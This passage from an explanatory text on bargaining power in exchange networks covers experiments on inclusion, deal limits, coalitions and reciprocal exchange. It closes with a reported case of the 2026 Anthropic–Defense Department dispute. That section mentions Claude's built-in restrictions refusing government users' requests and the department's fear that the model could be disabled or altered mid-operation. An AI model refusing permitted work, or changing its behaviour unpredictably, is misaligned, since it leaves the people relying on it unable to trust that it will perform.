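and x is 9.6. Nash's rule, under which both people gain equally from reaching agreement, is harsher. It requires x + 12 = 24 − x, so A gets only 6 points and B2 gets 18.

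These calculations assume that nobody thinks ahead during the first deal. But B1 can block the second deal, just as B2 can make the first one worthless. If A gets p points from B1, Nash's rule will later give A (24 − p) / 2 from B2. A's total will then be 12 + p/2, and B1 will get 24 − p. Setting these two gains equal gives p = 8, and A gets 8 points from B2 as well.

| How they bargain | A's points from B1 | A's points from B2 | A's total |
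|---|---|---|---|
| Deals are independent | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal resistance, no thinking ahead | 12 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Nash's rule, no thinking ahead | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Nash's rule, everyone thinks ahead | 8 | 8 | 16 |

In the last case, all three people end up with 16 points, even though A makes twice as many deals as either partner.

Adding partners makes this worse. If A needs n partners and everyone thinks ahead, A gets 24 / (n + 1) points per deal. That is 6 points with three partners, for a total of 18, and about 2.2 points with ten partners, for a total of 21.8. A's total stays below 24 however many partners there are. If the ten deals were independent, A would earn 120. More links raise A's degree and betweenness in the star, but each one adds a person who can block all the deals.

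Patton and Willer (1990), in *Connection and Power in Centralized Exchange Networks*, identified inclusion as a separate condition that earlier research had not recognised, and their experiments supported the prediction that it weakens the centre. The experiments don't settle which of the bargaining rules in the table is right. All the rules put the centre at a disadvantage, and they differ only in the size of that disadvantage and in whether it appears in the first deal or later.

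Having to complete several deals in a fixed sequence, which Willer's group calls ordering, can weaken someone's bargaining position further. Emanuelson explains that people under inclusion are weakest in the last deal, because they worry about losing what they have already agreed, while people under ordering are weakest in the first, because they worry about missing the profits they could still make. The person who controls the first deal is a gatekeeper and can charge for access to the rest. For example, patients have to pay a doctor before they can get certain medicines, and students pay tuition for years to get into some professions.

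A gatekeeper is therefore another kind of unavoidable go-between, seen from the side of the person who has to pay. *Inclusion and Ordering*, a later experiment, combined the two conditions. Resistance theory predicts that together they hurt the centre more than either does alone, and the paper reports effects even stronger than predicted. This may be because participants thought further ahead than the theory assumes. In the table, thinking ahead lowers A's total from 18 to 16 under Nash's rule, because A has something to lose in both deals.

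### Being able to do without one partner

The director's problem depends on needing all three actors. Willer's group describes such situations with three numbers: how many partners a person has (N), how many deals the person can benefit from (M), and how many the person needs before benefiting at all (Q). Emanuelson's predictions for a director with three possible actors are as follows:

| Partners (N) | Most deals useful (M) | Fewest deals needed (Q) | Type of connection | Who has the advantage |
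|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Exclusion | Director |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Null | Nobody |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Inclusion | Actors |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Inclusion and null | Nobody |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Inclusion and exclusion | Director |

The director is at the centre of the same star in all five cases and has the same centrality scores. In the last row, the director still needs two actors but has no use for a third, so one of the three will miss out. The actors compete for the two parts, so the director can do about as well as someone who needs only one actor. Having one spare partner moves the director from the weakest position in the table to one of the strongest.

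The fourth row is less convincing. The director would like to hire all three actors but can make the film with two, and Emanuelson expects even splits because the director can do without any one of them. But once one actor leaves, the other two become indispensable. If everyone foresees this and follows Nash's rule, the director gets about 9.1 points from the first actor, 9.7 from the second and 12 from the third. Having a spare partner then removes most of the director's disadvantage, but not all of it. Rong and Tang raised a similar doubt about the line of four, where carrying out a threat to leave would also change the threat's value.

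### Two ways to classify connections

Emerson and Cook's group classified connections as positive or negative, while Willer's group used exclusion, inclusion and null connections. Negative connection and exclusion overlap closely in the standard experiments, where each person can make one deal per round. The main difference is in what counts as positive. The strict definition from 1983 is close to inclusion or ordering. Neuhofer and colleagues use a looser definition, under which the trades are independent, and Willer's group would call this a null connection.

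A centre whose deals are independent should get an even split of each pool, while a centre that needs every deal should get less than half. A centre that is a critical go-between for many pairs may do very well. Someone who reads only that a network is "positively connected" can't tell which of these cases applies.

Counting deals avoids this ambiguity, but it treats all partners as interchangeable. The grocer with two farmers and one household has three possible partners, can use two deals and needs two. These numbers match the last row of the table, so the rule predicts that the grocer will have a large advantage over everyone. But the grocer can play only the farmers off against each other. The household runs no risk of exclusion because it is the grocer's only customer. The older classification handles this case better because it describes each pair of relations separately. The two farmers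 are negatively connected, and each farmer is positively connected with the household.

The two groups also disagreed about how to calculate power once they had classified a network. Takahashi and Yamagishi (1993), in *Power in Social Exchange Networks*, reviewed the dispute and proposed a new way to compute equal dependence, to overcome the limitations of the earlier power-dependence method. Their method predicted simulation results better than the path index did. Simulations are weaker evidence than tests with people, and equal dependence later did poorly in Willer and Emanuelson's comparison of ten theories.

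## Networks of 36 people: many partners and many deals

Most of the bargaining experiments so far used small networks and let each person close one deal per round. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (2010), Chakraborty, Judd and two other computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania instead had 36 people bargain at the same time and let some of them close several deals.

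During the session, the group played 18 scenarios three times each, for a total of 54 one-minute games. Each scenario combined a network with a set of deal limits. Each linked pair had $2 to divide. Both people could demand a percentage at any time, and they could close the deal once their demands added up to 100%. Participants moved to new random positions between games so that no position consistently had the better bargainers. They closed 1,271 deals, worth an average of about $70 per person for the session, or $1.31 per game.

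Participants saw their neighbours' offers to them, how many links each neighbour had, how many deals each neighbour could close, and the best offer each neighbour currently had from anyone. They could not see the whole network. Seeing neighbours' best offers probably matters a lot, because participants could tell when a rival had outbid them, so competition could take effect within a minute. In the 1983 experiment, people discovered the competition by missing out on deals over many rounds.

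### Partners, their partners and people further away

In nine of the games, everyone could close only one deal and some people had many more links than others. These games used three networks that had the same mix of well-connected and poorly connected people but differed in who was linked to whom.

People with more links got a larger share of each deal, with a correlation of 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that shares rose in a perfectly straight line with the number of links, and 0 would mean no such relationship.) People whose partners had more links on average got a smaller share, with a correlation of −0.60. Chakraborty and colleagues found much the same pattern among people with equal numbers of links, so this second result wasn't just due to well-connected people often having poorly connected partners.

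The pattern of links also affected how unequal the deals were. The larger share averaged about 62% when well-connected people dealt mainly with each other. It averaged about 68% both when their partners were mostly people with few links and when the links were mixed. Knowing how many links each person has is therefore not enough to predict how unequal the splits will be.

Another network tested whether people two steps away make a difference. It contained two groups of three people whose surroundings looked identical on the screen. All six had six links, all their partners had seven links, and everyone could close one deal. The difference lay in who else their partners could deal with:

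- The first group's partners could also deal with 20 people who each had only one link. This group got an average of 34.7% of a pool.
- The second group's partners could also deal with members of a tightly knit cluster, who had plenty of other options. This group got 57.1%.

The first group was in much the same situation as D, the middle person in the line of five. Each member had six links, but all six led to partners who could deal instead with someone who had no other partner. Twenty people in the network had only one link, and at most ten people can have been their partners, since everyone else belonged to one of the two groups or was one of the 20. At least ten of the 20 therefore went without a deal in every game, so the first group was bidding against people who had good reason to accept poor terms.

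A 34.7% share of a 24-point pool would be 8.3 points, compared with the 6.81 that D kept in the high-pay groups in 1983. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but each average covers at most nine deals, because three people held each kind of position in each of three games.

The economists Kranton and Minehart had already worked out how such an effect could arise. They trace each person's outside option along chains of possible trades, which they call opportunity paths, and show that even distant links can have a large effect on earnings. The experiment is one of the few direct tests of this idea in which participants could not see the links that affected their earnings.

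### Why hubs can do well and central people badly

These results make it easier to see how a position with many links can be strong on average while the middle of the line of five is weak. The table applies the three findings to that line, leaving out the low-value link between its ends:

| Position | Own links | Average links of partners | Average links of people two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
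| D (middle) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E (next to the middle) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| F (end) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on a person's share | Raises it | Lowers it | Raises it |

The Es have the best value, or tie for it, in every column. D has as many links as an E, but D's partners have more links on average, and the people two steps away have fewer. D has one more link than an F, but the people two steps from D have fewer links than those two steps from an F. This fits the finding that D and the Fs did about equally well in the high-pay groups.

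The signs in the last row also match those in the path index, but the experiment does not provide the weights needed to use the table to predict how many points each person gets.

In a large network with a few hubs and many people at the edge, a hub's partners often have few other options, so people with many links also tend to have weak partners, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. But a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's shares, so many well-connected people could still do badly. The correlation also doesn't show that someone in D's position could get better terms by adding a third partner like the Es.

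These findings concern degree, the number of links a person has. Chakraborty and colleagues did not report how people's shares varied with closeness or betweenness, the two measures that rank D first in the line of five. The result for hubs is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that central positions in general bring bargaining power.

### What a higher deal limit does to a star

Many central people are strong because the standard limit of one deal per round makes others compete to deal with them. In a star network with three outer people, each can deal only with the central person. If the central person can close one deal per round, two of the three miss out. With two deals, one misses out, and with three, nobody does.

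According to Whitmeyer, a person with only one partner is weak if that partner has more partners than allowed deals. Emanuelson sets the same threshold. By this rule, the centre of the star should have a large advantage with a limit of one or two deals and no advantage with a limit of three.

Skvoretz and Willer's 1993 experiments, which used networks of up to six people, support the general direction of this finding. According to Chakraborty and colleagues' summary, a person who could close only one deal got the larger share if they had several partners with no one else to deal with. That share was smaller when the person could close more deals.

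Even a limit of two could weaken the centre in practice, although someone still misses out every round. The invented rule from the line of three shows how this could happen. Under that rule, people add 3 points to their offer after missing out and take 1 point off after a deal.

| Centre's deal limit | Outer people who miss out | Change in the average offer per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | +1.67 points |
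| 2 | 1 of 3 | +0.33 points |
| 3 | None | −1 point, until the centre refuses |

With a limit of one, the average offer climbs from 12 to 23 points in about seven rounds. With a limit of two, the same climb takes 33 rounds, longer than the whole 1983 experiment. If people who missed out raised their offers by less than 2 points instead of 3, offers would not climb at all under a limit of two. A theory that predicts only the final outcome of competition would not capture this difference.

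Emanuelson applies the same idea to promotions. Staff who want to rise compete to please their supervisor, and this competition for a few valued places, rather than the hierarchy itself, concentrates power at the top. If promotions go to relatives or political allies, competition and obedience both weaken. Both should also weaken if there are enough promotions for everyone, just as the outer people in the star don't need to compete when the centre can make deals with all three.

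### The same position with different deal limits

The large experiment could isolate the effect of the deal limit because everyone had an equivalent position in some of its networks. In one, the 36 people formed a six-by-six grid with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours and the same score on every measure of centrality.

In one version, rows of people who could close one deal alternated with rows of people who could close three. When people from different rows dealt with each other, those limited to one deal got 57% of the pool on average, and those limited to three got 43%.

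Everyone in this version can reach their limit if each person allowed three deals makes them with both neighbours in their own row and one person from another row. But two people allowed one deal each can also deal with each other, which leaves the others with deals they cannot use. This resembles the line of four, and the advantage is about the same size, since 57% of 24 points is 13.7 and the inner people in that line got 13.58.

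In another version, the two limits alternated like the squares of a chessboard, so that everyone's partners had the other limit. The 18 people with a limit of three could have closed 54 deals in total, but their partners could close only 18. The people with a limit of one got 68%, significantly more than in the version with rows. Having partners with a high deal limit is an advantage, because those partners are likely to have room for another deal and have to compete to fill it.

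The two versions also differ in who earns more in total. In the rows version, someone who closes three deals at the group's average share of 48% earns $2.88, compared with $1.14 for someone with one deal at 57%. On the chessboard, people with a limit of three can average no more than one deal each, so they earn at most about $0.64 on average, while people with a limit of one can earn $1.36. Being able to serve more partners lowers people's share of each deal, but it may still raise their total earnings if there are enough partners for the extra deals.

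Three further networks varied that balance more gradually. In all of them, everyone had four links, and one group of people could close two deals while the other could close three. The researchers counted how many deals the second group would still want after dealing among themselves as much as possible:

| Deals the two-deal group could offer | Deals the three-deal group still wanted | Share of the two-deal group |
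|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 | 57% |
| 24 | 24 | 55% |
| 20 | 14 | 52% |

The participants could not see this balance, but it still affected their deals slightly, with a correlation of −0.19 between relative supply and the two-deal group's share. The two-deal group kept a slight advantage even when it had more deals to offer than the other group could use. A lower personal limit may help a little by itself, perhaps because someone who needs fewer deals can wait more easily.

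### When there is no limit

Before the main session, the researchers ran an earlier one in which people could make a deal with every neighbour. In that session, 82% of all deals were exactly even splits. At least four of the networks appeared in both sessions, and for three of them the researchers reported how unequal the deals were with and without the limit. The percentages below are the average size of the larger share in a deal, calculated from the researchers' measure of inequality:

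| Pattern of links | One deal per person | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Well-connected people mainly with each other | 62% | 51% |
| Mixed | 68% | 50% |
| Well-connected people mainly with poorly connected ones | 68% | 51% |

The network in the last row has hubs linked to people with few other partners, the arrangement that should favour hubs most. Yet the inequality almost disappeared once everyone could deal with all their partners.

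A hub that can make only one deal can press a partner by citing a higher offer from someone else, because taking that offer would mean turning the partner down. A hub with no limit on deals will take the other offer anyway, so that offer isn't an outside option. If the hub refuses the first partner, it frees up nothing to use elsewhere and loses its share of that pool. The partner loses the same opportunity, so the two bargain as if they were alone.

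Chakraborty, Kearns and Khanna modeled this situation in *Network Bargaining*. Their model predicts even splits as long as an extra dollar is worth as much to someone with many deals as to someone with few. They consider this assumption reasonable in a game where people can win only a few dollars. It may fail with larger sums, because a hub that already has many good deals might care less about one more.

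Even splits still leave a hub much better off overall. Someone with six partners and no limit on deals can earn $6 in a game, three times the maximum for someone with a single deal. The extra income comes from making more deals and gives the hub no bargaining advantage over any of its partners.

### Where the theories went wrong

The theories of extreme power fit the results of the main session less well than the general pattern might suggest. A third of the deals (423 of 1,271) were exactly even, and the average split was about 60 to 40.

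Equal dependence predicts that someone with at least two partners who have nobody else will get almost the whole pool. In the nine games with uneven links and one deal per person, it predicted at least 30 deals in which one person got 98% or more, but there were only six. Only ten deals gave anyone more than 90%, and nine of those were between a person with one link and a person with five or six. Extreme splits therefore occurred roughly where expected, but much less often than predicted.

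A model by Norman Braun and Thomas Gautschi, which uses only a person's own links and their partners' links, correctly predicts the direction of both effects. But it predicts no difference between the two groups of three people who matched on both, although one group got over 20 percentage points more than the other. The model also does not include deal limits, while later bargaining theory, as in Chan (2019), gives each person a separate limit.

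Limited time is one likely reason there were few extreme splits. According to Skvoretz, rounds in the South Carolina experiments usually lasted three to five minutes, and people bargained for many rounds. The Pennsylvania games lasted one minute, after which everyone moved. In the line of three, where repeated competition has time to take effect, the splits are usually far more lopsided. Small stakes may have had a similar effect, since getting another 10% from a partner was worth only 20 cents.

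Some people also seem to have preferred no deal to a bad one. The group closed 92.1% of the deals that were possible under the limits, almost the same share as a computer that closed available deals at random. More than half of the lost value came from pairs who could still have made a deal but did not. This happened in 36 of the 54 games. Some of these pairs may have run out of time.

The earlier session provides a hint that people refused deals out of stubbornness. When everyone knew that deals cost nothing to close, participants closed 72% to 85% of the possible deals, depending on the network. In other games, they believed that a partner might have to pay a fee, although nobody did, and they closed 93% to 97%. People may accept a smaller share more readily if their partner might have a good reason for asking for more. But the games with possible fees came in the second half of the session,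 so practice could explain at least part of the increase.

The rest of the lost value came from people pairing up in ways that left others stranded. Agranov and Elliott (2016), in *Commitment and (In)Efficiency*, later studied this problem in much smaller markets. They found extensive losses because people's bargaining positions changed as others reached agreements and left. Letting people back out of agreements reduced the losses significantly.

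All 1,271 deals in the main session also came from the same 36 people, whose shared habits could have influenced every game. People who took longer to close deals got larger shares, with a correlation of 0.67. Positions were random, so it's unlikely that the patient bargainers happened to get the good ones, but another group might not have split so many pools evenly.

### How common large advantages are

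The small networks that researchers chose for their experiments may have made extreme power look more common than it is. Van Assen (2003), in *Exchange Networks: An Analysis of All Networks up to Size 9*, classified 142,660 networks and found that only 4% were strong-power networks, compared with 43% of the 51 networks that had appeared in the literature. Researchers had a good reason to choose strong-power networks, since large effects are easier to detect.

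Later work on large networks supports this. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Willer, van Assen and Emanuelson proposed in 2012 to divide networks that are too large for most theories into smaller ones. Their method identifies links that nobody will use and areas where people bargain as if the rest of the network did not exist. Experiments and a simulation supported the method. The researchers also found that differences in power shrink as a network becomes denser, meaning that more of its possible links exist. Extra links give people with little power other possible partners. The method seems to work only in networks with low density.

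The 4% figure is not a reliable estimate for real markets either, because a list of all possible networks probably contains mostly dense ones. There are far more ways to arrange a moderate number of links than a very small number. Real trading networks can be sparse. For example, an employer with one vacancy and many applicants is close to a star with a deal limit of one.

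## Coalitions, information and exchange without contracts

An employer with one vacancy and many applicants can keep pay low as long as the applicants compete. If they agreed on a minimum wage and kept to it, the employer could no longer push pay below it. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, earlier experiments kept weak people from forming coalitions, which are groups that bargain as a single unit. The usual laboratory rules also make every agreement binding and generally stop a pair from giving anything to a third person. Researchers have since changed these rules to find out whether strong people keep their advantage.

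### Weak partners who bargain as one

Emerson expected weak people to combine against a strong partner. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Cook and Gillmore tested this with a network of three people. The links had different values, which made one person stronger than the other two, and the weaker two could form a coalition. They often did, especially when power was very unequal. The strong person and the coalition then split the profits almost equally.

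The line of three, B–A–C, shows why a coalition has this effect. Suppose A gets 20 of the 24 points in each deal when B and C bargain separately. B and C each get 4 points in half the rounds, or 2 per round on average. If they bargain as one, A has only one possible partner. Neither side gets anything if the talks fail, so their outside options are equal and they should split the pool evenly. A then gets 12 points, and B and C get 6 each, three times their earlier average, although A still earns twice as much as either of them.

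A coalition of B and C is hard to hold together. Suppose they only promise each other to insist on an even split, and still make separate offers. Each gets a deal half the time and averages 6 points. If B breaks the promise and offers A 13 points, B gets 11 every round and C gets nothing, so C has to respond. Each can gain by outbidding the other until A's share reaches 22 points. B and C are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by breaking the promise, but both would be better off if neither did. A doesn't have this problem, because A always gets a deal. Borch and Willer analysed strong-power networks in this way in 2006, and their experiments supported the prediction that coalitions of weak people counteract the strong person's power.

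In larger networks, someone can also profit from a coalition without joining it. In the line of five without the low-value link, D and the Fs each average 8 points per round if all three insist on an even split and miss out equally often. If D instead offers an E 13 points, D gets 11 points every round, while the Fs, still holding out for 12, average 6. Either F could do the same to the other two.

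Simpson and Macy gave participants this kind of opportunity in 2001. The theory predicted that coalitions with more members than necessary would break up, because one member could leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. The coalitions didn't show this instability. Neuhofer and colleagues suggest that each member may have expected others to leave in the next round, which would make their own membership necessary. In 2014, Walker and Willer gave weak participants made-up reports of what the others thought about forming a coalition, so any effect came from what participants believed about each other. Apparent support made coalitions more likely, and they formed more often in small networks than in large ones.

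### Seeing the whole network

Cook's group usually hid the network from participants, while Willer's group showed it to them. *Information and the Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1994) identifies this as a key difference between the two research traditions, and one that had received little attention.

In the line of five, the Es did about as well in the high-pay groups of 1983 as in Borch and Girard's data, where participants could see everything. Full information evidently didn't restore the middle person's power. The two experiments also differed in other ways, though, which could have hidden a modest effect of information on the splits.

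In the 1978 star, strong people asked for less after they learned how unequal the profits were, so one might have expected the Es to get less once everyone could see how well they were doing. The South Carolina procedure may have weakened this restraint, because participants usually took each position in turn. Someone who gets 4 points out of 24 can expect to be on the other side of the deal later. An uneven split is easier to demand or accept if everyone will have had similar chances by the end of the session.

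Full information may also make some of the learning unnecessary. The Es needed many rounds to gain their advantage in 1983, but in Emanuelson's eight networks the strong people's shares did not differ significantly between early and late periods. This is weak evidence because all eight were weak-power networks, which leave less room for an advantage to grow.

### Why the timing of a deal matters

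People who can see the whole network can also see how it changes during a round. In Borch and Girard's line of five, the E who had not yet made a deal averaged 18.8 points when the first deal left a line of three, and 13.9 when it left only an F as a possible partner.

These averages, together with how often each kind of deal came first, give an estimate of what people could expect if they let others go first:

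| Position | Points from closing the first deal | Expected points if others close first |
|---|---|---|
| E (next to the middle) | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| F (end) | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| D (middle) | 6.5 | 2.2 |

(The estimate counts a missed deal as zero and assumes that D and the Fs get the same terms from an E at each stage.)

An E loses nothing on average by waiting, because the chance of ending up in the middle of a line of three offsets the risk of having only an F to deal with. D and the Fs lose by waiting. D loses the most, because it cannot get the fairly even split that an F may get after D and an E make a deal. D therefore has the strongest reason to settle quickly, but it closed a first deal less often than an F did. These results come from 12 observations, so small differences between the figures mean little.

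Timing matters less if an early deal doesn't leave anyone short of partners. In the line of six, where everybody can pair off, the people next to the ends averaged between 12.3 and 12.7 points at every stage. In the line of seven, people in the same position averaged 16.4 points in first deals, 18.3 when an early deal left them in a favourable shorter line, and 13.1 when they had only one partner left. These differences follow the predicted order, but Borch and Girard did not find them statistically significant.

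### Favours instead of agreements

People often help each other without agreeing on anything in return. One colleague might check another's report today and hope for advice next month. Sociologists call this reciprocal exchange, as opposed to the negotiated exchange in most of the experiments so far. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, compared the two in the laboratory. They expected people to use their power less in reciprocal exchange. This was true on average, but the results supported only some of the more specific predictions.

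Molm and colleagues propose that this is because the two forms of exchange expose people to different risks and require them to use power differently. In a negotiation, powerful people can wait for better offers from those left out of earlier deals. In reciprocal exchange nobody makes offers, so powerful people gain by returning favours less often than they receive them. This is risky, because a partner who gets too little back may stop giving.

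Suppose each person in the line of three can give one gift per round, from which the receiver gets 12 points and the giver loses none. B and C can give only to A, so A receives 24 points. A can give to only one of them per round, so B and C average 6 points each if A alternates. A gets four times as much as either partner, compared with ten times in the earlier example with negotiated deals. If A always gives to B, C may stop giving, leaving A with 12 points, the same as B. A therefore has to keep both partners hoping for a gift, whereas in a negotiation C would probably offer A more after missing a round.

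Molm later argued that the form of exchange also affects which motives a theory should consider, including avoiding losses and returning favours as well as getting the largest reward. All of these motives could restrain the strong person in the example, who could lose two regular givers.

Outside options still matter when people exchange without agreements. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (2001), in *The value of exchange*, found that people have more power over a partner when their exchanges with others are worth more. This held for both negotiated and reciprocal exchange, and in networks with many or few alternative partners. The value of the alternatives had about as strong an effect as their availability. Emerson's account of dependence therefore applies to reciprocal exchange too, even though people take less advantage of a partner's dependence there.

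In an experiment reported in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) found more trust and stronger emotional commitment in reciprocal exchange, where people give without a guaranteed return, than in negotiated exchange, where agreements are binding. People have little opportunity to prove that they are trustworthy when an agreement is binding, because they have to keep it anyway.

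People's feelings are not a reliable guide to how equal a relationship is. Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2006), in *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange*, assigned 40 students to one negotiated and three reciprocal forms of exchange, ten to each. All the students were at a disadvantage, and their partners were computer programs that produced comparable benefits in each condition. The more closely reciprocal exchange resembled negotiation, the more conflict students perceived and the less fair they thought it was. Conflict is easier to see in negotiation because a low offer is openly at the other person's expense, whereas someone may fail to return a favour for innocent reasons, such as being busy.

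The students also kept exchanging favours with unfair partners far more often than they reached negotiated agreements with them. A negotiation gives a weak person a clear chance to refuse bad terms, whereas in reciprocal exchange that person may keep giving in the hope that the next favour will be returned. Molm's first result therefore doesn't imply that weak people are always better off without contracts.

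The two forms can also occur in the same relationship. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Molm, Melamed and Whitham found in 2013 that negotiated deals between people who also did each other favours produced less inequality and more commitment than deals between people who only negotiated.

### Group identity and other people's needs

People in strong positions may also hold back because they care about the others. Lawler and Yoon (1998), in *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, described some networks to their members as a single group with a shared identity. In those networks, central people, who had the advantage in this experiment, exploited those at the edge less.

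The shared identity didn't change how attached individual pairs were to each other. Successful deals brought partners closer when they had equal power, but not when one was stronger, as the earlier work on commitment would suggest. The central people's restraint therefore probably came from belonging to the same group, not from affection for a particular partner.

In *Need-based Justice in Social Exchange Networks*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2017) gave people a more concrete reason to hold back. They put 162 students into groups of three, arranged as a line or as a triangle in which everyone could deal with everyone else. Each group had 24 points and could make only one agreement. Unlike in the standard experiment, the two people who made the agreement could also give points to the third. Each participant had a need, which was the number of points they had to get before they could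 earn extra money from tasks such as adding numbers or answering quiz questions. These needs differed in size, but everyone knew everyone's needs, and the 24 points were always enough to meet all three.

The table shows how often agreements did so:

| Needs of the middle person and the two outer people | Line of three | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 5 | 64% | 78% |
| 9, 1 and 5 | 53% | 78% |
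| 5, 9 and 1 | 42% | 56% |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 36% | 61% |
| 5, 9 and 0 | 61% | 67% |
| 5, 1 and 12 | 25% | 44% |

(The triangle has no middle person, so the first number there is just the need of one of the three.)

If the two people making an agreement had cared only about themselves, they would have given the third person nothing. No group would then have met all three needs, except in the fifth row, where one person needed nothing. The actual percentages are far higher, but they are lower in the line than in the triangle in every row. Kittel and colleagues estimate that the odds of the middle person in the line having their own need met were almost five times those of someone in the triangle, while an outer person's odds were about half those of someone in the triangle.

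Even when nobody in the line had any needs, most agreements were close to an equal three-way split, so needs were not the only reason for generosity. Some middle people still used their position to get much more. In the standard line of three, the middle person commonly gets 20 points or more.

Several differences could explain this. Pairs could include the third person. Each group also made only one agreement before the experimenters formed new groups, so outer people couldn't outbid each other round after round. Before bargaining, participants had ranked possible distributions and learned which one their group preferred, which may have made them think about fairness. The experiment can't separate these effects, but it shows that a large advantage can depend heavily on the usual rules.

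### When the strong person ends up behind

Full information, favours, a shared identity and other people's needs can all affect the size of the gap, but none of them put the weak people ahead, as coalitions sometimes did. In *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods*, Simpson and Willer (2005) added penalties that removed the incentive to profit from a coalition without joining it. In negatively connected networks, weak people then earned substantially more, and the strong person got less than half.

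If neither side has an alternative, one would expect an even split, so the loss of alternatives alone doesn't explain why the strong person got less. The procedure may have contributed. Coalition members usually make a single joint offer and share the proceeds equally, and a strong person who expects them to hold firm may accept a poor offer to avoid getting nothing.

Coalitions had no effect on the splits in networks where people could deal with several partners independently, because nobody had to outbid anybody else and there was no competition for a coalition to end. Simpson and Willer also found that networks with the same splits between individuals can offer different rewards for acting together. In a star with three outer people, for example, long competition could bring the centre's share close to 24 points per deal, whether the centre is limited to one deal or two. If the three outer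 people combine and get half of every pool, they share 12 points (4 each) when the limit is one deal and 24 points (8 each) when it is two.

Social status can also counteract the effect of a person's position in the network. Neuhofer and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Thye led participants to believe that their partners had higher, equal or lower status. People with higher status earned more, even in weak-power networks, so status may be enough to make up for a small structural disadvantage. It doesn't follow that status could offset the much larger disadvantage of the people at the ends of a three-person line.

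The most direct way for weaker people to reverse a stronger person's advantage is to make a deal without that person. In a 1957 board-game experiment, Vinacke and Arkoff gave one of three players enough weight to beat either of the others alone, but let any two form a coalition. The strongest player joined a coalition in only 28.9% of cases, while each of the other two did so in more than 85%.

Uncertainty about whether an agreement will last can have a similar effect. *Too Big to Prevail* reports an experiment on coalitions whose members settle the final split only after they have joined. A strong player can suffer because they could demand a larger share later, which gives the others reason to choose a weaker partner. A binding agreement would help the strong player by making a promise of fair terms believable.

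Leaving out the strong person works only if the others can gain something without that person. In the line of three, B and C have no pool to divide between themselves, so they can refuse A's terms together but can't replace A.

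## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: leverage in a supply dispute

Outside the laboratory, customers can often replace a strong supplier, but switching may take months. That delay mattered in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War) disagreed over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its Claude AI models. Neither side gave way, and the department replaced Claude in about seven months.

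### How much the military relied on Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it was the first developer of frontier AI models to deploy them on the government's classified networks. Officials had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

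In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), mentions intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by the contractor Palantir.

The terms of use for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

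### Two accounts of the dispute

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. As far as Anthropic knew, the two restrictions had never affected a government mission.

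In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Defense Department spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military decisions.

The department also doubted that Claude would work when needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation. A federal appeals court took these doubts seriously in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over Claude's use in an operation abroad had then left the department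 unsure whether Claude would perform.

The fear of a sudden shutdown had little basis. The California district court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or switch off a model once it was in place, and the government stopped relying on the claim that it could. The refusals were real, but in one case a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation abroad, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

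### The ultimatum and the replacement

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other suppliers. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits.

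Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the same time.

It is less clear what the rivals accepted. In January, Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, so OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably agreed to it. The California court mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he later apologised for the memo's tone. If that layer ruled out some uses, OpenAI's terms were closer to Anthropic's than the dispute suggests.

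In early March the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September the department was about to move the last classified work to other suppliers.

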